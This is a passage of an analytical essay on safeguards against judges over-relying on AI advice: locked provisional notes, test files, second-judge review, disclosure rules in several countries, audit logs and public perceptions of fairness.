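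A court shouldn't encourage judges to depart from advice just for the sake of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. The reported averages imply that the advice was right about three-quarters of the time, and that participants rejected roughly 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They had a slight ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, but not enough for overriding to improve their accuracy.

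The court could require the judge to give a specific reason for any change from the locked note, such as a document she had overlooked, a precedent she had not known about or a flawed step in her reasoning. "The system recommended it" would not count. This rule applies the idea that AI advice has no authority of its own and can offer only substantive reasons. Rachlinski and colleagues' finding that explaining a decision reduces anchoring gives the rule some support. But people can usually find a reason for a view they have already adopted, and a language model will readily generate one. The reasons may also turn into stock phrases after a few months.

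### Test cases and training

A judge who has seen fifty sound memos in a row may stop checking. Courts could counter this with test files that contain deliberately wrong advice. A memo might cite a real appeal decision for a point it doesn't support, or leave out a tenant's email. Judges would know that test files exist but not which ones they are. The files would have to be fictional or long settled, because nobody should plant an error in a live case.

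Test cases would also measure how often judges accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, which is what the court most needs to know. Results for an individual judge would be rough. If she accepts 3 of 10 wrong memos, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Results pooled across forty judges would be far more precise, and publishing only the pooled figure would keep a chief judge from using the tests to pressure a colleague. The court would have to pay for the time judges spend on made-up cases. The tests might also keep judges alert, but that is a guess.

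Training alone may do little. In Pakistan it greatly increased judges' use of JudgeGPT, but judges who use a tool more don't necessarily catch more of its mistakes. Green and Chen tested a form of training in which some people learned the true outcome after every prediction. These people's accuracy fell to about the level of people who had no risk score. Each outcome was a yes or no, and people reacted by making more extreme predictions. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, similar feedback had no effect. Benk and Miller found that people who received recommendations required less evidence after ten practice puzzles than they had at the start, so practice with a tool may even increase its influence.

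Buçinca and colleagues report that in medicine, interventions at the moment of decision have reduced diagnostic errors more than teaching doctors about bias has. Courts should probably spend the first training hour on examples of the legal errors their own system makes, and rely on the software and the procedure for the rest. A judge who knows, for example, that the system often overstates what a precedent decided can check for that error.

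### A second judge

A second judge who has not seen the advice can catch an error that the advice caused. She would read the file and the legal sources, then write her own short note before talking to her colleague. Agudo and colleagues recommend something similar for disagreements between a person and an AI, but did not test it.

Carro and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Of the methods they tested for combining several laypeople's answers, weighted voting did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar people, those who were outnumbered were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. In diverse panels the pattern reversed. Judges in one court have similar training and read the same law reports, so the second judge should write down her view before the two discuss the case.

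This requires a second reading of the file. In the earlier invented example, the judge and the AI disagree in 29% of cases, so a second judge who read only those would add 29 readings for every 100 cases. That would miss the cases in which the first judge agrees with the AI because its advice misled her. To catch these, a court could compare the advice with the locked note instead of the final ruling, and add a random sample of cases in which the note and the advice agree. It should also limit the second judge to questions of law and documents, because she has not heard the witnesses and the parties are entitled to have the judge who heard them decide the facts.

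### The deposit case from start to finish

Suppose the file in the deposit case also contains a receipt showing that the wooden floor was twelve years old, and the judge misses it on her first reading. The table shows one possible workflow for her. No experiment has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What happens | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | The judge reads the file with highlighted passages that help either side. The system lists the statute, the two decisions and the article, and labels each as binding or persuasive. | Highlighting saved law students time. The labels rest on argument. |
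| 2. Locked note | She writes: "The email proves that the floor was undamaged. Deduct £600, repay £1,200. Least sure whether the appeal decision prevents this." | Laypeople judged better before seeing wrong advice, but most of the benefit disappeared once they saw it. |
| 3. Advice | The system sets out the points for each party in the same format. It suggests no winner and no sum. | Two-sided advice helped laypeople. Recommendations moved real bail judges, which supports leaving them out. |
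| 4. Contrary precedent | She sees the key paragraphs of the appeal decision, with the best argument for distinguishing it. | Argument. A contrary adviser can also mislead. |
| 5. Checking | One point for the tenant cites the receipt, which appears beside it. The judge also reads the appeal decision and finds that the tenant there had never described the flat in writing. | Argument, for printing sources beside the claims. |
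| 6. Revision | She lowers the deduction to £400 because of the floor's age, keeps her view of the email, and gives a reason for each. | Explaining a decision reduces anchoring. Requiring reasons for agreement rests on argument. |
| 7. Judgment | She writes the ruling herself. The system then lists questions that the draft leaves unanswered, without answering them. | Judges' experience that writing exposes mistakes, and argument. |
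| 8. Second judge | If the court selects the case, a colleague reads the file and the sources, but not the advice or the note, and writes her own view of the law. | Combining laypeople's votes improved accuracy. The rest is argument. |

The advice changed the result by £200, and the change is easy to defend because the receipt was already in the file. If the system had instead recommended a deduction of £400, the judge might have reached the same figure without looking at the receipt, and neither she nor anyone else could have explained why she chose it.

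The whole sequence is too slow to use for every £1,800 claim. A court with a long backlog could keep the locked note and leave out the suggested outcome in all cases, since these steps take the least time. It could save the contrary precedent and the second judge for cases in which the law is unsettled or someone's liberty is at stake. It would still save less time on small claims than the vendor promised.

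## How parties, higher courts and the public can check the influence

The safeguards described so far operate inside the judge's chambers, and they fail if a court doesn't adopt them or a judge gets around them. The losing party, an appeal court, an auditor or the public would then have to notice that the judge follows AI advice too readily, but none of them can directly observe how she reasons.

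### What courts have to disclose

The Los Angeles and Riverside policies that LAist describes cover only documents written entirely by generative AI, which matches the state's minimum. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), courts that allow generative AI must require a label on any work for the public that "consists entirely" of its output. An earlier draft from the council would have required disclosure when AI output made up "a substantial portion" of the work.

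The labeling requirement, as finally worded, is easy to avoid. A research attorney could have the tool write a tentative ruling, correct one date and publish it without a label. The state rule also doesn't cover judges' work on deciding cases. A separate standard does, but it says only that judges "should consider whether to disclose" AI use in content for the public.

Even the stricter draft measured how much of the text came from AI, which is a poor guide to AI's influence on the decision. Suppose one judge decides the deposit case on her own and has AI write up her conclusions. Another reads the AI's advice, "Order the landlord to repay £1,800", accepts it without much thought and writes the ruling in her own words. A rule based on the share of AI text would flag only the first ruling, although AI had more influence on the second decision.

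Interim guidance for U.S. federal courts from July 2025 leaves users to decide whether to disclose AI use, but recommends that they consider whether and to whom to disclose it, and whether disclosure fits with confidentiality and other duties (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) attribute American courts' cautious and fragmented approach partly to the courts' concern for judicial autonomy.

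Brazil's courts keep better records of AI use but don't necessarily tell the parties about it. Under the resolution of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, a judge who uses generative AI to help draft a ruling may choose whether to mention it, but the court's internal system must log the use automatically. The bar, prosecutors and public defenders get access to audit and monitoring reports. A defender could learn from these reports that a system makes frequent mistakes, but not necessarily that it advised the judge in her client's case. The log can also miss some uses, because judges whose court offers no suitable tool may subscribe to a commercial one, and the court then depends on them to report their use.

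Colombia comes closest to informing the parties, because its Constitutional Court called for judges to be open about how they use AI. But a party who first learns of the advice from the judgment cannot respond to it before the case is decided.

### Whether the parties should see the advice

The parties' right to answer is a reason to show them the advice itself, because a notice that "AI assisted in this case" gives them nothing to respond to. They would receive the advice before the ruling, as they would an Advocate General's opinion. Supporters of full disclosure also want a right of reply, because an AI memo is more likely than an Advocate General's opinion to contain a factual mistake that only a party would spot.

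The argument against disclosure is that judges need to deliberate in confidence so that they can try out a bad idea and drop it. If the parties could read everything a judge consulted, she might stop asking questions that made her look undecided, and the losing party would appeal against the AI's memo instead of the ruling. Courts keep law clerks' memos confidential for similar reasons.

An Argentine court has accepted a strong version of this argument. A trial judge in the province of Chubut convicted a man in a ruling that still contained a chatbot's remark that a section was "ready to copy and paste". The appeal chamber annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial. It thought nobody could verify how the judge had arrived at the reasons, even though the ruling might look well reasoned.

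On 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed that decision in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that an appeal court reviews the reasons a judge states, not the way she reached them. It reasoned that deliberation is secret and that making her account for the materials she used or discarded would threaten her independence. Chubut has binding rules on judges' use of AI, but breaking them doesn't invalidate a ruling unless the breach seriously affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The court sent the case back to a new panel to hear the defendant's original objections.

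The decision is coherent, since judges have always picked up ideas from textbooks and colleagues without listing them. But the court also required human control over AI to be real, critical and exercised before the ruling. If deliberation is secret and the judge need not keep a record, a party has almost no way to show that the judge's control failed to meet that standard.

The comparison with clerks only partly justifies keeping AI advice confidential. Confidentiality protects a clerk who tells the judge that her favourite argument is bad. A language model doesn't need that protection, but the judge's side of the exchange does deserve it. A court could therefore give the parties a standard memo that the system produces from the file before the judge types anything, and keep her questions and provisional note private. This wouldn't work for a chatbot, because its answers reveal what she asked.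 Sharing the memo would also slow down small claims, because each side would want time to reply.

### Two American orders

Two federal court orders from the summer of 2025 show which mistakes outsiders catch. On June 30, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit accusing the drug company CorMedix of misleading investors. On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the errors in both orders.

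| | Mississippi | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Parties who weren't in the case, four unknown individuals, misquoted state law, claims the record didn't support | Invented quotations, inaccurate quotes attributed to the defendants, cited cases with the wrong outcome |
| Who found them | The state's lawyers | The company's lawyers |
| Source of the AI text or research | A law clerk using Perplexity | A law school intern using ChatGPT |
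| What the judge did | Replaced the order | Withdrew the opinion and issued a new one |

The lawyers who found the errors represented the side that had just lost, so they had a reason to check every line. They could also settle whether a quotation was real by looking for it in the decision. A tenant without a lawyer might not have checked the quotations.

AI's role took longer to become known. According to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, the letter from CorMedix's lawyer didn't mention AI. Wingate first described the mistakes as "clerical". In a footnote to the final New Jersey opinion, the court said only that it had mistakenly issued "a preliminary draft". In October, after press reports and questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, both judges confirmed that AI had been used. By then they had removed the faulty versions from the public docket, but a copy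 of the Mississippi order survives as an exhibit to a motion.

Wingate (2025) wrote that the errors didn't affect the core legal reasoning or the result. Neals (2025) stressed that the intern had broken chambers policy and that the draft had skipped the usual review. In August, Neals again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. The claim may have been strong enough to survive under any analysis, or the first opinion may have influenced the second, and the public record is consistent with both.

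If the intern's research had contained only real cases and accurate quotations, nobody would have written to the court. The judge could have adopted its analysis without thinking, and the opinion would have looked like any other. The new checks in both chambers deal mainly with the kind of error that was discovered. Wingate now has a second law clerk review each draft and attaches a printout of every cited case. This should catch invented cases, and the second clerk may question a weak argument, but that clerk also starts from a draft that already has a conclusion. Neals wrote down his ban on generative AI, but noted that ordinary research tools now contain AI that users can't avoid.

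### What an appeal court can and can't see

An appeal court reads the evidence and the judge's reasons, and decides whether the result is legally correct or at least one that a reasonable judge could reach. That test works well if the AI advice contained a clear legal mistake. If the judge in the deposit case follows a memo that gets the statute wrong, a higher court can correct her without knowing that the memo exists.

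Appeals are a poor check on anchoring. In the earlier example, a recommendation moved the judge's deduction for the floor from £400 to £500. Both figures were reasonable, so an appeal court would uphold the £500. Appeal courts usually give trial judges some latitude on such questions because the trial judge heard and weighed the evidence herself. That justification is weaker if much of her figure came from the system, but the appeal court has no reason to suspect that it did.

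Written reasons have also become weaker evidence of a judge's thinking. Appeal courts used to take thin or confused reasons as a sign that a judge hadn't worked through the case, but a language model can write fluent reasons for either result. The Chubut appeal chamber was worried about this, even if annulling the conviction was the wrong remedy.

Most rulings never reach an appeal court. Pakistan's appeal rate, for example, is low. A dispute over a £1,800 deposit is seldom worth the cost of an appeal, so appeals are least likely to check the small claims for which courts most want AI advice.

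Occasionally a party finds direct evidence of AI's influence. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* describes a Colombian trial for sexual offences against a child. Before closing arguments, the defence found in the digital case file a signed draft conviction with an 18-year sentence and a full assessment of the evidence. Colombia's Supreme Court found signs of generative AI in the draft. The trial court said that someone had uploaded the file by mistake and that it wasn't a final decision. The Supreme Court still moved the case to another judge, because the draft's existence created reasonable doubt about the first judge's neutrality.

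The timing was the decisive problem, and would have been a problem even if the judge had typed every word himself. But AI makes it much easier to produce such drafts early. The defendant got a new judge because of an upload error. If the draft had stayed on a private drive, the closing arguments would have gone ahead and the same text might have become the judgment.

### What logs could show

An auditor can look for patterns that can't be seen in a single case. If the software records the judge's provisional note, the advice and the final ruling, a court can calculate how often she overrides the advice, how long she has it open before accepting it, and how often she changes her mind after reading it.

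The override rate is the easiest of these to misread, for the same reason as the agreement rates in Wisconsin and Utah. Suppose two judges each receive advice in 100 cases, and both always follow advice they already agreed with.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional note already agreed with the advice | 85 | 50 |
| Provisional note disagreed | 15 | 50 |
| Switched to the advice after reading it | 5 of 15 (33%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
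| Overrides in the final rulings | 10% | 25% |

When the advice contradicted her own view, judge A switched less often than judge B did, although her lower override rate makes her look more deferential. This comparison is uncertain because A had only 15 such disagreements, so her true rate of switching could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%. The log also doesn't show whether the switches were improvements. To find that out, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the cases without seeing the advice.

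Time records can show that a judge spent too little time to read a draft ruling, but not that the judge read it. A judge who approves a twenty-page draft after forty seconds almost certainly hasn't read it, but one who leaves it open for forty minutes may have studied it or been doing something else.

Logs are most useful when a court pools them and sorts them by type of case and party. In Virginia, judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, a pattern that no individual appeal would have revealed. A court could check its own records for similar patterns, such as judges overriding advice more often when it favours tenants. If it found that judges almost never change their minds in debt cases but often do in family cases, it could ask whether the debt advice is better or the judges are just busier.

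A court could misuse the figures by penalizing judges who depart from the advice. A judge with a high override rate may be careless, or she may be the only one who has noticed that the system misreads the appeal decision on inventories. If her promotion depends on the rate, she has a reason to follow advice she thinks is wrong. Punishing low override rates would be no better, because judges would start rejecting good advice to look independent.

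In Brazil, the bar, prosecutors, defenders and civil society have seats but no vote on the national committee that oversees court AI. The listed purposes of the automatic log are statistics, monitoring and possible audit, not discipline. But Ramos (2026), in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*, points out that the council that regulates AI in the courts can also take over disciplinary cases and impose sanctions on judges. A safer arrangement would give each judge her own figures, publish only pooled ones, and keep individual figures from anyone who decides on promotions or discipline. An exception might be sensible where there is strong evidence that a judge has not read her drafts, though a court should have to state it in advance. Auditing would then be compatible with most of the Chubut court's concern for independence, because no judge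 would have to justify what she consulted in a particular case.

### Fairness in the eyes of the public

Courts depend on people accepting decisions they dislike, so public views of AI advice matter. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

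Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human alone. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the difference, even when the reviewer hardly scrutinised the recommendation. It closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

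People sometimes care more about what the human does. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, an earlier study of predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that people gave the best fairness ratings to machine predictions with high human involvement. Perhaps people assume that a judge is careful even when they hear that her review was brief, but neither result shows this.

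Another set of experiments seems to point the other way. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) found that people attach less moral force to a ruling the more AI contributed to it. *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026) describes one scenario, in which a court decides what a statute allows people to do in a public park. In the three versions of the scenario, the court used no AI, used it only for research, or approved an opinion that AI had researched and written. The text of the ruling was the same in all three.

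When AI did both jobs, participants thought the ruling had less moral authority, was less able to shape people's moral beliefs and was less informative about social norms. When AI did only the research, the ratings fell less. Avery takes this as an answer to those who think AI does no harm to the law's standing as long as it remains a subordinate tool.

So a human judge who uses AI seems as fair as one who doesn't, but her ruling has less moral authority. Both findings can be true because the researchers asked different questions. A tenant might think the judge treated her fairly and still feel less obliged to respect a ruling that a machine helped write. The tasks also differed. Chen and colleagues studied mostly bail, sentences and awards, where a recommendation may seem like one more piece of information, while the park case depended on the meaning of a law. The amount of human control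 is a less convincing explanation, because light review was enough to restore perceived fairness in one study, and using AI only for research was enough to reduce moral authority in the other. Asking both questions about the same rulings would show which explanation is right.

Avery also considers the objection that public trust hasn't measurably fallen where courts have adopted AI. He replies that adoption is still early and that much of it is out of public view. If he is right, disclosure could lower trust by telling people about AI use they hadn't known of. That gives courts an incentive not to disclose, which may be one reason to require disclosure rather than leave it to each judge.

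The fairness results create a second bad incentive. If people are as satisfied with a glance as with a careful review, public opinion won't push a court to require the careful one. A high fairness rating therefore can't show that the judge made the decision herself. Participants in these experiments were at least told who had done what, while the tenant in the deposit case may know only that a judge signed the ruling.
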